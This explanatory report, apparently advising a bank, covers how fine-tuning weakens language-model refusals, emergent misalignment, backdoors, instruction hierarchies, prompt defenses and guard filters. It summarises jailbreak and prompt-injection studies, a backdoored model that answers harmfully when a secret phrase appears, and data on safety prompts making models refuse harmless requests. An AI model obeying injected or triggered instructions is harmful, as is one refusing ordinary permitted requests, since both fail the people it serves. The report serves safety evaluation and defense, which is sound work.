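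If 100 of the bank's daily requests were harmful and resembled the ones in this test, Llama-3.1-8B would answer about one of them before training, and between 34 and 59 after LoRA training on general instructions. If the bank trains the model only to sort messages into categories, the results for mathematics and medicine are probably a better guide, but OLMo's result is a reason to check the model's refusals after training.

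### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues examined the models' hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes for every token.

They used linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier with one list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*. It scores a hidden state *h* in the same way that RoBERTa's output layer scores a label:

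score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The researchers ran 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests through each original model. They chose *w* and *b* so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low. Then they applied the probe, with the same *w* and *b*, to the fine-tuned versions, using requests that they had not used to fit it.

Freezing the probe makes the test stricter, because a frozen probe succeeds only if the original way of reading the distinction between harmful and harmless requests still works. A new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model could find that distinction even if training had changed how the model stores it.

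Cao and colleagues fitted probes for every layer at two token positions. One was the last token of the user's request, when the model has read the whole request. The other was the last of the few fixed tokens that chat applications add after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

At each position, the researchers measured how far apart the two groups of requests were:

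separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

They then divided the separation after fine-tuning by the separation before. A result of 1 means the probe works as well as it did on the original model.

At the end of the request, the result was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including the version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median was 0.87 in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by less than 10 points and 0.38 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while the harmless requests had stayed where they were.

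One test request asked for instructions on robbing a bank. Just before Llama-3.1-8B answered, the request scored 1.02 on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Training on GSM8K barely changed the score, to 1.01, and the model still refused. Training on Alpaca instead lowered it to 0.52, and the model began to write a plan.

The same held when the researchers compared requests within one model. In models with weakened refusals, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median position of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the ones it later answered were at 0.95. The models still represented these requests as harmful but refused them less often.

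### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses that information to generate its answer. Cao and colleagues therefore do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals; it might only accompany them.

In the same study, a frozen probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, also worked less well just before the answer in every fine-tuned model. So training disturbs that position in general, although the length probe's decline followed the loss of refusals much less closely. The harmfulness probe at that position also flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 1% to 6% for the probe at the end of the request. It probably detects something close to the model's tendency to refuse. If so, its lower scores are partly another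 measure of the drop in refusals, and the more informative finding is that the probe at the end of the request kept working.

That finding is somewhat weaker for unfamiliar requests. Cao and colleagues' probes were less accurate on requests from other collections, even in the original models. In models with weakened refusals, the separation fell to a median of 84% of its original size at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

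Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found one direction in Llama-3-8B's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests, and another that separates complying answers from refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful requests moved only slightly along the harmfulness direction but much further towards compliance, and they remained clearly separable from harmless ones. This analysis covered only one model, so it adds less evidence than Cao and colleagues' analysis of 138 models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model.

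Researchers have to change a model's internals to show which parts it actually uses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, choosing weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The models then produced far less harmful text, even under jailbreaks, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Recognising harm and producing it therefore depend at least partly on different weights. The altered models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice, which would matter to a bank using them.

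### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause a broader problem called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models on insecure code. Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusal, in which the model helps with requests it would previously have refused.

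Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work that found it across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 LoRA. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little corrective training quickly reversed the effect, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

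How misalignment is measured probably explains part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a 2026 result in which the measured amount of misalignment changed substantially when the same outputs were scored with different judges or thresholds. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies from one test question to the next.

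There is stronger evidence that narrow training draws on something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from a model's hidden states throughout training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Orgad and colleagues reduced misalignment by removing a few weights before training, and the model still learned the narrow task.

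These studies caused emergent misalignment with data unlike a bank's correctly sorted messages. Old chat logs could resemble that data if they contain misleading advice from staff, so the bank should check them before training on them.

### Gentler training

The easiest remedy is to stop training earlier or use a lower learning rate. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

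Early stopping looks less promising for ordinary refusals, because they weaken quickly. Cao and colleagues tested some of their LoRA models during training. In those that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400 and 22 by the end. The learning rate may matter more. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each update) generally weakened refusals more.

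### Changing the training data

The bank can also remove the examples most likely to weaken refusals. DataShield does this by giving each training example a score:

score = (*h*(training answer) − *h*(model's own answer)) · *v*

Here *v* is the direction that separates complying answers from refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues calculated it from 100 harmful requests, using one complying answer and one refusal for each. The two *h* terms are average hidden states at the layer where that direction is clearest. A high score means the example would pull the model further towards compliance than its own answer would. To save time, the program estimates the model's own answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt instead of generating it.

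The researchers took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest with LoRA. The table gives harmful compliance on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Before training | After training on everything | After training on the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
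| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

(Some rows in the full results for Dolly are identical for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests a copying error, so the figures for Llama-3.1-8B are safer to rely on.)

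Filtering reduced compliance with harmful requests in every case, but most models still complied far more often than before fine-tuning. Training on less data probably explains little of the improvement, because another filter, GradSafe, removed the same share of the Alpaca examples and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance only to 58.3%.

Sorting 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with 40 hours on two for SEAL, another rival method. The bank would also lose a fifth of its training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not report how that affects accuracy on the task, so the size of the method's main drawback is unknown.

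Their scores also help explain why some datasets do more damage. Open questions and brainstorming were much more common among the 1,000 riskiest Dolly examples than among the 1,000 safest, and the riskiest answers were longer. The safest examples more often involved classification, extracting information or answering questions about a given text. Some of the risky examples were not entirely harmless. One taught the model how to help a child fake a fever to stay home from school, which an ordinary filter for harmful content could easily miss.

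This is good news for a bank training a model to sort messages, but less so if the model will write open-ended replies. But a model trained on short answers may seem safer than it is, because a short answer to a harmful request often contains too little to count as help.

Another option is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Qi and colleagues mixed different numbers of them into Alpaca before training GPT-3.5 Turbo:

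| Safety examples added | Answers with the worst harm rating |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Even the best result was more than three times the original 5.5%, and doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 did not improve it further. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the added refusals made the model less useful. For the bank, the obvious danger is that the model learns to turn away customers who are reporting fraud.

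### Constraining the weight updates

A developer with access to the weights can restrict what training is able to change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, modified LoRA for this purpose in a method called GuardSpace. They first ran harmful requests through the original model and recorded the inputs *x* that reached each layer. They then added a fixed matrix *P* to the usual LoRA product, so that the layer computes with

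*W*′ + *BAP*

where *W*′ holds the frozen weights. They chose *P* so that *Px* = 0 for the recorded inputs. Whatever *B* and *A* learn, *BAPx* is then also zero, and the layer treats those harmful requests as it did before training. *B* and *A* also start from the parts of the original weights that contribute least to the layer's response to harmful requests, which leaves the more important parts frozen.

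Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared GuardSpace with AsFT, an earlier method with the same aim. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three tasks, 2.40% of answers were harmful with GuardSpace and 8.13% with AsFT. Task accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 69.75% compared with 67.87%. On GSM8K alone, 3.6% of answers were harmful with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, and accuracy was 28.0% and 26.0% respectively.

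So this protection need not reduce accuracy, but the model dates from 2023 and newer ones may behave differently. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the recorded inputs and combinations of them. The changes that training made to the layer can still affect how the model handles a harmful request unlike any in the sample.

### Testing refusals after every run

None of these methods reliably restores the original refusals, so the bank has to measure refusals again each time it trains the model. Cao and colleagues' results varied so much with the seed that a result from an earlier run is not enough, even if the bank uses the same data and settings. The bank should send the same harmful requests to the model before and after training, with the system prompt it will use in practice.

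Some fine-tuning providers check the finished models themselves. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories, including self-harm, hate and advice on illicit acts, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. It blocks a model if too many of its answers in any category fail. Developers can see which categories failed, and OpenAI still advises them to run their own tests.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the most advanced model it offered for fine-tuning, describes two checks. Before training, the service scans the data and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The data scan does little about the problem Qi and colleagues found, because Alpaca and Dolly are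 harmless by ordinary standards, but the test after training could detect it.

Neither company lists fraud as a separate category. Microsoft's categories are violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm, so a model that had started writing phishing messages on request might pass. The bank would need to add requests about scams, stolen identities and money laundering to its own tests.

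A provider's check can also change without notice. A customer reported on OpenAI's developer forum (*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*) that a model had failed the safety test although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same seed and settings, had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence.

Even a good test can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of their test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests also contained a secret phrase. This matters mainly if the bank uses a model that someone else has fine-tuned, or training data from a source it doesn't trust.

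OpenAI's check will end when its fine-tuning service closes. If the bank downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers, no provider will test the trained model before customers use it.

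## Can the prompt itself keep an application safe?

The easiest safeguard to add is a few sentences in the system prompt. The bank could write "Refuse any request that could help someone commit fraud", and the rule would accompany all 100,000 requests a day without any training or a second model. A rule like this makes a model refuse more often, but it can't guarantee a refusal, and it usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests too.

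### One stream of tokens

The rule is weak because it reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the customer's message and any uploaded letter. Marker tokens usually show where each part begins, but the model has to learn what they mean during training. Some models have no separate marker for the system prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B's chat format puts the developer's instructions inside the user's turn, as Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Language Models Choose Sides*.

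A program can't solve this by separating instructions from data beforehand, because the same words can be either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The same email, read by the assistant, may be plain information in one conversation and a request to share those details in another.

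### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They proposed training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI now ranks its own system message first, followed by the developer's message (here, the bank's system prompt), the user's message and tool outputs.

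Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that the *i*th source allows, starting with the highest-ranked. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Suppose the bank forbids revealing other customers' data. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, some responses satisfy both the rule and the request, so the assistant should follow both. If the customer asks for a neighbour's balance, no response can satisfy both, and the assistant should ignore the request. The definition works best for rules with clear limits. People can disagree about which responses break a vaguer rule, such as one against responses that "could help someone commit fraud".

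Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. An attacker model wrote a message that conflicted with the rule, tried it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it several times. GPT-5-Mini then earned a reward if its response still obeyed the rule.

A model can earn such rewards by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so the researchers included harmless tasks in which a refusal counted as failure. Without these tasks, the model's average score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also mixed conflicting and compatible instructions, by having Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt.

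The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But when 127 paid testers could keep revising their attacks, they still got the model to break the rule in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. Only 0.4% of attempts on the trained model succeeded, but the testers made an average of 52 attempts per task. A persistent customer could do the same to the bank's assistant.

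### How well the ranking holds

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message contained the other, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases.

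The researchers also put both rules in the user's message to see how much the source mattered. Gemma-4-31B followed a rule 45 percentage points more often when the rule was in the system prompt. The difference was 19 points for a smaller Gemma 4 model and close to zero for the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B followed a rule 29 points less often when it was in the system prompt.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) suggests that a model can give too much weight internally to the user's request. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found some evidence for such a process in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe predicted which rule the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% when the prediction used only the type of conflict and the wording style. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable direction to the hidden states raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%.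 A bank that uses a commercial model can't make this correction itself because it has no access to the hidden states.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including many commercial ones. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6% of cases. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, as in a prompt injection, they followed the user's request in 69.6% of cases.

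Models obeyed limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time but a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. The bank can therefore expect "do not discuss tax" to work better than "do not use the card-freezing tool". If the assistant shouldn't use a tool in some conversation, the application should not provide it.

McCauley and colleagues also compared three versions of the same rules. The first stated only the rule. The second added warnings, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also prescribed an exact refusal, and the model passed only if it obeyed the rule and gave that refusal.

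| Model | Plain rule | With warnings | With warnings and a prescribed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The lower average in the last column may only mean that models failed to give the prescribed refusal. The warnings clearly helped, at least against users who openly asked the model to break the rule. Most of the requests would have been harmless without the rule, so these results measure how well models rank instructions rather than how well they refuse dangerous requests.

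The newest models do better still on their makers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the model may resist other kinds of attack less often. Good results with text may also not carry over to images. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), models that followed system prompts well in text did not reliably do so when requests included images, which matters to a bank whose customers upload photographs of letters.

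### Adding examples to a safety prompt

Examples that a developer adds to improve accuracy can also change how well a safety rule works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They took requests from four benchmarks: AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (300), SG-Bench (1,442) and XSTest (450). The first three contain harmful requests, while XSTest also contains harmless ones that sound harmful. The researchers applied six known jailbreaks to every request and used a guard model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

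They compared two system prompts. One gave the model a role, starting with "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant". The other stated a task, starting with "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". Both told the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then added three examples, which were either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. They defined the interaction effect as

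Δ = safety rate with the system prompt and examples − safety rate with the system prompt alone

The system prompts worked well without examples. On AdvBench, the safety rates of five models ranged from 52.0% to 86.5% with no system prompt, from 90.8% to 98.8% with the role prompt, and from 77.4% to 96.5% with the task prompt. The table shows how the examples changed the safety rates, in percentage points.

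| Model | Role prompt, ordinary examples | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, ordinary examples | Task prompt, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that, on average, ordinary examples raised the safety rate by 2.0 points with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 with the task prompt. Examples of refusals raised it by 2.2 points with the role prompt and lowered it by 8.7 with the task prompt. The largest gain with the role prompt was 4.5 points; the 4.3 in their introduction is the largest gain from ordinary examples. The largest gain in the whole table, 4.7 points, came with a task prompt, contrary to the general pattern.

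The averages of +2.0 and −6.6 don't cover the same models. The −6.6 includes the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, which did worse with examples in every condition, but the +2.0 leaves it out. The +2.0 also looks too high, because the other four models averaged +1.4 points, and the average reaches 2.0 only if Llama's small loss is left out as well. Across all five models, ordinary examples changed the safety rate by +0.1 points with the role prompt and −6.6 with the task prompt. Much of the loss with the task prompt comes from Qwen-7B-Chat. Without that model, the average is −3.0.

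The gain disappears in the averages for all four benchmarks. Ordinary examples lowered the safety rate by 0.6 points with the role prompt and 3.0 points with the task prompt, and examples of refusals lowered it by 0.9 and 4.0 points. The evidence that examples can weaken a task prompt is therefore better than the evidence that they strengthen a role prompt. Both effects vary widely between models.

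### Does the theory explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues present theorems to explain why adding examples might affect the two prompts differently. One treats the model as if it were calculating probabilities for different kinds of behaviour, so that safe examples make "safe assistant" more probable. Another uses the fact that a model's attention weights add up to one, so added examples leave less attention for the instruction.

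These arguments apply equally to role prompts and task prompts. Safe examples should also make safe behaviour more probable after a task prompt, and they should also draw attention away from a role prompt, since it occupies the same position. The theorems predict opposite effects only if we also assume that one process dominates for roles and the other for tasks. An instruction may also remain just as effective when it receives a smaller share of attention.

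The researchers did not measure attention, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses. They argue that refusals do more damage to a task prompt because they are longer than ordinary examples, but the refusal is the shorter of the two examples they print. Without the reasoning model, both kinds of example did about the same damage (6.9 and 7.0 points).

The prompts' wording may be a simpler explanation. The experiment used only one wording of each prompt, and the two differ in more than role and task. The role prompt includes the instruction to "always prioritize user safety", while the task prompt mentions helpfulness first. Testing several wordings of each prompt would show whether the distinction between roles and tasks matters.

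The models in the table have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test any leading commercial model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) adds one refusal to prompts for larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, but does not compare role prompts with task prompts. On this evidence, the bank has no good reason to choose a role prompt, but it has reason to retest refusals whenever it adds examples, even ones that only show how to sort messages.

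### More refusals of harmless requests

A safety prompt can prevent harm either by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or by making it refuse more of both. Wang and colleagues' XSTest results can't separate these effects, because the researchers also applied jailbreaks to the harmless requests.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated them with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then

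*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals separate the two groups better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts that varied in priority (such as refusing harm or answering directly) and level of detail. On average, *c* was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for every model. More detail also made the models more likely to refuse. *c* fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with those that covered uncertain cases, while *d*′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

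For a model with these average values, the more detailed prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Among the ten open models, which all received the same 850 requests, *d*′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received at most 30 requests, so this analysis provides little evidence about how they compare.

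The trade-off can be much steeper. *PsychoSafe* (2026) added a safety prompt to Qwen3.5-27B and tested it on XSTest without jailbreaks. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but so did refusals of harmless ones, from 13.2% to 24.0%. By Gupta and Tanwisuth's formulas, *d*′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while *c* fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so the prompt mostly made the model more willing to refuse. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also found that prompts stressing safety led to more refusals of harmless requests.

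Most of the bank's customers ask nothing that sounds dangerous, so these rates apply to only some of its requests. Suppose that 1,000 customers a day ask harmless questions that sound suspicious, such as how thieves get into accounts, and 100 people make harmful requests. At the rates for Qwen3.5-27B, the safety prompt would stop about 20 more harmful requests a day but also turn away 108 more honest customers.

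Training can make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. In *PsychoSafe*, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of the harmless requests, depending on the system prompt. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. The bank would probably gain more by comparing several models on its own harmful and harmless requests than by making the rule stricter.

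## How do the filters around a model work, and what do they miss?

The bank can put filters around whichever model it chooses. A filter checks the request or the answer separately from the model, so a customer who gets the model to ignore its system prompt still has to get past the filter. In 2026 the leading laboratories run filters that stop most known attacks of a few very dangerous kinds and block few ordinary requests. The guard models a bank can download are less reliable. They often miss requests unlike their training data, and they can't check anything the application doesn't pass to them.

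### Where a filter can act

The simplest filter is a set of rules that ordinary program code applies before any model runs. Rules work well when the text to stop has a fixed form. For example, the bank's software can recognise a sixteen-digit card number and remove it before passing the message on. Lists of forbidden words work less well, because honest customers use the same words as criminals. A rule that blocks "stolen card details" stops someone trying to sell card numbers, but it also stops a customer whose card a thief has just used. The seller can get around the rule by misspelling a word.

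A program can also learn how much weight to give each word. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) trained a word-weight classifier to separate harmless Chinese questions about law and compliance from harmful requests. It was 95.4% accurate on new questions of the same kind, but only 53.3% accurate on a broader set of safety questions.

A guard model that checks the request can take whole sentences into account. It runs before the main model, so it has no access to the answer. A second guard can check the answer before the customer receives it, which may catch a jailbreak whose wording looked innocent. This guard usually needs the request as well. For example, "Yes, that wording sounds convincing" is harmless in a reply about a letter to a landlord, but not in a reply about a text message that imitates the bank.

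Most chat applications display an answer as the model writes it. A filter that checks only the complete answer would make the customer wait, so some filters check repeatedly while the model is writing and can stop the answer partway. By then the customer may have read the beginning.

### How a score becomes a decision

Many guard models calculate one number for "unsafe", *u*, and another for "safe", *s*. The softmax formula turns the two into a probability that the text is unsafe:

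*p* = *e*ᵘ / (*e*ᵘ + *e*ˢ)

Suppose a customer asks how thieves get into bank accounts, and the guard calculates 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.0 for "safe". Then *p* is 73%. The application compares this with the developer's threshold. With the same guard, it blocks the question at a threshold of 50% and allows it at 80%. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

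Developers can use ordinary traffic to choose the threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most thresholds for Anthropic's filters so that each filter would flag 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. The bank could do the same with 100,000 past messages by finding the score that only 100 of them exceed.

The guard's probability is not enough on its own, because it depends on how common harm was in the data used to adjust the guard. Chen's trained guard gave probabilities that were accurate to within about one percentage point on average, but 369 of the 607 test questions were harmful. The odds that a question from that set is harmful therefore start at 369 to 238, or 1.55 to 1. If the guard gives a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the wording of the question has multiplied the odds by 9 / 1.55 = 5.8. At the bank, where perhaps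 one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same evidence raises them to 5.8 to 999, a probability of about 0.6%.

Several systems run a filter that needs little computing first, and one that needs more only when necessary. Chen's program accepts the word-weight classifier's verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", if its probability is at least 70%, and otherwise runs the guard model. In a live test, the classifier settled 123 of 130 questions by itself. Its confident mistakes never get a second check, as with the intent classifiers that pass on only uncertain requests. Anthropic's first stage cannot block anything and passes every suspicious exchange to a second stage, so its false alarms use some extra computing but don't turn anyone away. A harmful exchange that it fails to flag still goes through.

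### When most blocked requests are harmless

Let *s* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the share of those that the guard catches, and *F* its false positive rate. Then

share of blocks that are correct = *sH* / [*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*]

Suppose again that 100 of the bank's 100,000 daily requests are harmful and that a guard catches 90% of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, only 8.3% of its blocks are correct. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more:

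| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 64% |

Harm may be even rarer than this in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. That figure covers only one policy, and it counts the model's answers before any filter, not harmful requests. In 100,000 turns, a guard with the same error rates would catch about eight of those answers and block 1,000 acceptable ones.

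False blocks also fall unevenly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two widely used guards, WildGuard from the research institute Ai2 and Llama Guard 3 from Meta. Their results imply these numbers of blocks per 100 requests:

| Type of request | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 100 | 81 |
| Harmless, but easily mistaken for harmful | 78 | 10 |
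| Ordinary and harmless | 13 | 1 |

Customers reporting fraud or asking how to avoid it are the most likely to write something in the middle row. The bank would do better to send a flagged message to an employee, or to a version of the assistant that cannot move money, than to end the conversation.

### A written policy or labelled cases?

Some guards receive a written policy in their prompt with the text to check. The bank could tell such a guard to block requests for messages that imitate the bank but allow questions about recognising such messages. It could change this rule the same day. Other guards learn what to block from thousands of examples that people or other models have labelled.

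Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 guards on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, works from a written policy. Its F1 score was 87.0% on requests and 81.4% on answers. The best trained guards, both less than half its size, scored 91.2% on requests (PolyGuard-8B) and 86.1% on answers (YuFeng-XGuard-8B). However, gpt-oss-safeguard was better than the others at naming the kind of harm in a request. In one error, it treated a harmless overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. A bank's policy would need to distinguish the two very clearly.

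Training can correct mistakes of this kind. In Chen's study, a small model with only a general instruction to check for safety wrongly blocked 85 of 238 harmless questions (35.7%) that contained alarming words, such as whether posting certain slogans would be a crime. After training on labelled questions, the model blocked one. Its accuracy on the broader safety test fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, but adding general examples to the training data raised it above its original level. The untrained model had only 322 million parameters, so the experiment does not show how a large guard model with a detailed policy would perform.

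Trained guards often do worse on data from sources they weren't trained on. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard separately on three public datasets. The table gives each version's F1 scores for harmful requests.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
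|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test, the guard trained on data from the same source scored best, by 5 to 15 points. The datasets define harm somewhat differently, so part of the other guards' loss probably comes from unfamiliar labelling rules, as it did for the prompted classifiers that Šuppa and Kopčan studied.

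Anthropic combines the two approaches by writing a policy, which it calls a constitution, using it to produce training examples, and training a classifier on them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with almost all biology questions blocked. It then rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Both steps together took several weeks. A guard with the policy in its prompt would not have needed the retraining.

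### The filters that leading laboratories run

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked requests with one classifier and answers with another. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

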